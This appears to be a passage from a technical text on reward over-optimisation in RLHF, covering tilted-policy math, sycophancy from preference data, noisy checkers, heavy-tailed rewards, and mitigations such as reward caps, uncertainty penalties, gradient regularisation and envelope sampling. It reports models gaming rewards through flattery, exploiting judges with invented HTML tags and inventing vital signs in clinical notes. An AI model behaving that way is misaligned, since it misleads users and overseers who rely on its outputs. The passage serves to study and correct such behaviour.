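The formula for the tilted policy holds whether or not the reward is right. The average of $\mathbf{1}_G$, which is 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, is $p_0$ under the reference. Under the tilted policy it is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\mathbf{1}_G\, e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Since $Z$ is the reference's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, the difference between the two is

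$$p^* - p_0 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{1}_G,\, e^{r/\beta})}{Z} = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)(m_G - m_B)}{Z}$$

where $m_G$ and $m_B$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference's good and bad responses. So $p$ rises at the optimum exactly when goodness and $e^{r/\beta}$ are positively correlated under the reference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded property of a response. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one here.)

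With a strong penalty, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the condition reduces to whether good responses have the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, $m_G$ and $m_B$ depend mostly on the highest rewards in each group. A few overrated bad responses can then make $m_B$ larger than $m_G$, even if bad responses score poorly on average.

### A worked case of over-optimisation

Suppose good responses have a probability of 0.20 under the reference, as in the running example, and earn a reward of 1. Among the bad responses, flattering ones have a total probability of 0.01 and earn 1.2, while the others have a total probability of 0.79 and earn 0. If we draw one good and one bad response from the reference, the good one has the higher reward 98.75% of the time, so this reward would look excellent in an accuracy test.

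| β | Good | Flattering | Other bad | Mean reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.024 | 0.578 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.860 | 0.117 | 0.023 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.730 | 0.270 | 0.0001 | 1.05 | 1.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.268 | 0.732 | below 0.0001 | 1.15 | 3.22 |

As β decreases down the table, the mean reward keeps rising, but the probability of a good response peaks at β ≈ 0.20 and then falls. As in the earlier variant where D scored 1.5, the peak occurs where good and bad responses have the same mean reward. Here, that happens when flattering responses make up five sixths of the probability on bad responses. Below β ≈ 0.046, the optimal policy gives good responses less probability than the untrained reference did.

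Stopping an exact natural-gradient run early has the same effect as using a stronger penalty, so the same rise and fall can occur within a single run. At β = 0.05, $p$ would rise to 0.860 after 5.7 units of time and then fall towards 0.268. The reward would keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss the fall in $p$.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton were the first to measure this curve systematically, in their 2022 work on scaling laws for reward-model over-optimisation. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true preferences and found that its score and the training reward diverged as optimisation continued. Ackermann and colleagues cite the same work for the observation that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve the final result. We would expect this if stopping early could always replace the penalty.

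In real runs, however, the policy's distance from the original reference doesn't alone determine when true quality starts to fall. Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation tests showed this, since resetting the reference helped.

### How preference data can reward agreement

The flattering responses in the example resemble sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong, which often becomes stronger after training on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to comparisons between one response that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each such pair, they convert the share of labellers who prefer the agreeing response into log-odds, then average these over all the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labellers' choices and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses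 minus that of the correcting ones.

The learned reward can favour correction on average even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are $0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 4.595$, or −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

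Labellers might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They also conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses.

One experiment tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. It used factual questions with an added mistaken belief from the user, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model was instructed to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, which public reward models then scored. Agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This shows how the reward models score the instructed responses, but the theorem's averages are over responses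 a policy would write without being told whether to agree or correct, and those may differ.

They then used best-of-N sampling on two groups of prompts, one where the mean score favoured agreement and one where it favoured correction. As the number of samples N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. This result is partly built into the test, since a reward model's scores both defined the groups and selected the responses. However, the scores that defined the groups were given to a different model's responses, so the preference carried over from one set of responses to another. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the corresponding model before that training.

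The proposed correction subtracts a constant λ from the reward of agreeing responses when the user's belief is false. Subtracting λ divides their average exponential by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, so sycophancy stays at the reference's level if

$$\lambda = \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

and no correction is needed if this is negative. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference, the result is the one closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. If we treat the flattering responses in the table as the agreeing ones, λ is 0.28 at β = 0.05. Their probability stays at 0.01, and $p$ rises from 0.268 to 0.99. At β = 0.2 the required λ is 0.51, so a developer who changes β has to recalculate the penalty.

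Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction. The correction needs an agreement detector and knowledge of which beliefs are false. A policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it exploits the reward's. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### Random errors in a checker

Some errors have no pattern. Suppose a checker accepts each good response with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and each bad one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate, deciding afresh every time. The average gradient then depends only on the expected rewards, which are TPR for good responses and FPR for bad ones. The reward gap becomes

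$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

With natural gradients and unscaled rewards, the log-odds settle at $\ell_0 + J/\beta$. Rad and colleagues show that the sign of $J$ also sets the direction of learning in GRPO, because dividing by a standard deviation doesn't change its sign.

Whether training raises $p$ depends on the checker's TPR and FPR, not on how many right and wrong answers it accepts. If a model is right 1% of the time, a checker with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 accepts about eleven wrong answers for every right one. Training still raises $p$, because a right answer is nine times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward.

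Without a penalty, $p$ tends to 1 if $J$ is positive and to 0 if it is negative. With a KL penalty, $p$ settles somewhere in between. For example, with $J = -0.1$ and $p_0 = 0.2$, training with natural gradients would settle $p$ at 0.144 for β = 0.25 and at 0.033 for β = 0.05. The penalty limits the damage from a misleading checker, but $p$ settles above $p_0$ only if $J$ is positive.

Rad and colleagues tested the change of direction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with groups of eight responses and five runs per setting. They flipped unit-test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of validation problems.

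| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly large compared with the modest gains at $J = 0.3$. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown longer as the model got worse, so more of them hit the length limit and scored zero. All these runs had β = 0, so they don't test the balance with a KL penalty.

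The two settings with $J = 0.3$ differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. False positives are worse here because they make the rewards on a hard problem more variable. If every problem had the starting success rate of 12.8%, the effective gap would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect the result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, with slower final convergence under false negatives.

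They summarise the effect of noise with positive $J$ as "rate, not fate": it delays success but doesn't prevent it. The runs were too short to confirm this, and the claim depends on errors being fresh each time. Unit tests usually accept the same faulty program on every run. If errors are fixed for each response, the optimum favours the accepted bad responses over the rejected good ones, and the odds of a good response change by a factor of

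$$\frac{\text{TPR}\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - \text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - \text{FPR}}$$

With fixed errors, the factor multiplying the odds of a good response approaches a limit of TPR/FPR as β falls. Suppose $p_0 = 0.2$, the TPR is 0.9, the FPR is 0.3 and β = 0.25. The optimal $p$ is then 0.734 with fresh errors and 0.419 with fixed errors. Lowering β further cannot raise the fixed-error value above 0.429, which is the share of good responses among the reference policy's accepted responses. When errors are fixed, the checker's quality therefore determines the final value of $p$ as well as how fast $p$ rises.

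### Rewards without an upper limit

A learned reward can also make very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty protects against them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their answer depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$.

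If it is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has a mean reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and leaving the proportions on each side unchanged. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean reward. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{P_{\text{ref}}(r > t)}$$

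which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 from $10^{-12}$ to 0.001 increases the mean reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, giving the same rewards a probability of 0.001 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. In both cases 99.9% of responses come from the same distribution as before, so the mean reward can rise substantially while $p$ changes by at most 0.001.

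The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

They also consider a reward that is the sum of true quality $V$ and an error $X$, where the two are independent under the reference and neither is heavy-tailed. They prove that quality then rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided $V$ has no upper limit. The tails must also be light enough for the optimum to exist at every β, which rules out exponential tails. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent and $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, the distribution of $V$ at the optimum is the same as if there were no error.

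Independence between error and quality is a much stronger condition than having no bias. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every quality level, but only responses of middling quality have any error. Nearly all responses with extremely high scores are then middling ones with a large positive error, so average quality falls back to its starting value. The error in the worked example above also depends on quality, since only bad responses have the error of 1.2.

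To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha and a reward model based on Pythia-1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama.

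These measurements suggest that heavy tails were not a practical problem for the two models, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured to dependence between error and quality. If that is right, checking a reward model's tails won't reveal the more common fault. However, the measurements cover the reward and not its error, and no search can cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

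### Capping the reward or subtracting uncertainty

Capping the reward removes heavy tails and guarantees that changes in log-odds stay within the limit of $R/\beta$. It can also help with ordinary over-optimisation. In the worked example, a cap of 1 gives flattering responses the same reward as good ones, which raises $p$ at β = 0.05 from 0.268 to 0.952. A cap of 1.1 raises it only to 0.730. The right cap depends on where good responses stop and overrated ones begin, which a faulty reward gets wrong. A cap also discards real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were clipped.

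Another approach lowers the reward of responses about which the reward model is uncertain. Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule by imagining an adversary who picks the worst distribution of rewards for each response but pays β times the KL divergence from the estimated one. The resulting reward is

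$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over the estimated distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then $\tilde r = \mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Three existing rules turn out to be special cases or approximations. They use the models' mean score, their lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The first is the limit for large β and the second the limit for small β.

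The correction grows as the penalty weakens, which is when over-optimisation is worst. Suppose the scores from several reward models have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for flattering responses, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for good ones. At β = 0.05, the corrected rewards are 0.8 and 0.975, and $p$ rises above 0.99. If the scores varied as little for flattering responses as for good ones, the correction would be the same for both and wouldn't help. This may well happen when the reward models are trained on the same biased comparisons.

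Estimating the variance is also hard. Hahami and colleagues note that with five reward models the estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and that at small β the normal approximation can give a value below the lowest score from any of the models. Subtracting the variance term comes from a decision to guard against the worst case. Their paper, which is theoretical, shows that the subtraction doesn't follow from the Bayesian interpretation of the optimum, because treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence and averaging over uncertainty gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which favours uncertain responses.

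### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how training searches for a maximum. They argue that responses which exploit a reward often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the response would lose most of the score. Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \rVert^2$$

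Computing the extra term exactly would require second derivatives, so the code approximates it. It takes a gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, takes a second gradient on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two. In one set-up, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

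The next table compares gradient regularisation with an ordinary KL penalty, using the same measures as the earlier comparison of runs with and without a penalty.

| Task and training reward | Model size | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 52.8% | 59.2% |
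| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gains are largest with the weak judge, which gave unregularised models higher scores for adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers tuned the strength of each method on AlpacaFarm, so that comparison is fairer than the one on GSM8K. When they repeated the whole 1.5B procedure with new reward models, gradient regularisation had its clearest lead with the less accurate ones, but resetting the reference did slightly better with the most accurate.

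The method also improved accuracy on a benchmark of harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, to 57.6% compared with 54.8% without regularisation. On the hardest fifth of the problems, accuracy without regularisation fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, but with regularisation it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

The explanation is less well supported than the results. The proof assumes normally distributed actions in a continuous space and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption holds for text with one correct answer. In the worked example with free logits, the added term would not distinguish good from flattering responses at the end of training, because the gradient vanishes at any maximum. The benefit must therefore come from which maximum a network approaches or the path it takes. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour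 a wrong maximum if that maximum were flat.

### Choosing which responses to check

If the reward is wrong mainly about rare responses, a developer who checks typical ones will probably miss the error. In the worked example, a sample of eight responses from the reference policy has only an 8% chance of including a flattering one, but the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives a flattering response nearly three-quarters of the time.

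Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study where to spend a small budget of expert labels. Labels drawn from a distribution $q$ turn the original reward into a corrected one, $r$, and training then optimises against $r$. If $h$ is the true reward, the final policy's shortfall from the best value of the true objective is at most

$$\frac{C}{2\beta}\, \mathrm{Var}_q(h - r)$$

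where $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy between the optima for $r$ and $h$ raises a response's probability above its value under $q$. (Their β is also the reciprocal of the one here.) If $q$ is the reference and the labels happen to miss the flattering responses, $C$ is at least 73 at β = 0.05, so a tiny average error on typical responses guarantees very little.

Their method, envelope sampling, takes every reward function within a chosen distance of the original and finds, for each response, the highest probability that any of the corresponding optimal policies gives it. It then draws responses for labelling in proportion to these maxima, which minimises the worst-case $C$. In practice, a developer trains a trial policy against the uncorrected reward, samples from it, and keeps rarer responses with higher probability. Labelling the trial policy's ordinary output may reveal only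 the most overrated fault, and once the developer has corrected that, further training can shift the policy towards the next one.

In a controlled test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the optimum exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% of the time at the optimum for the judge's reward, with β = 0.25. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the model's own answers, but it was 2.1% after 256 labels from envelope sampling. Labelling every answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

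In the second test, which was closer to practice, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge scored the notes for completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another language model use them to rewrite the judge's instructions, and trained with the revised instructions.

| Notes labelled | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
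|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The difference in quality between the two labelling methods was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Most of it comes from avoiding a drop in quality, since the better method barely raised quality above its starting value. A language model supplied the "expert" labels and the quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show that physicians would agree with them. The theory also assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the original reward, which a developer usually can't verify.
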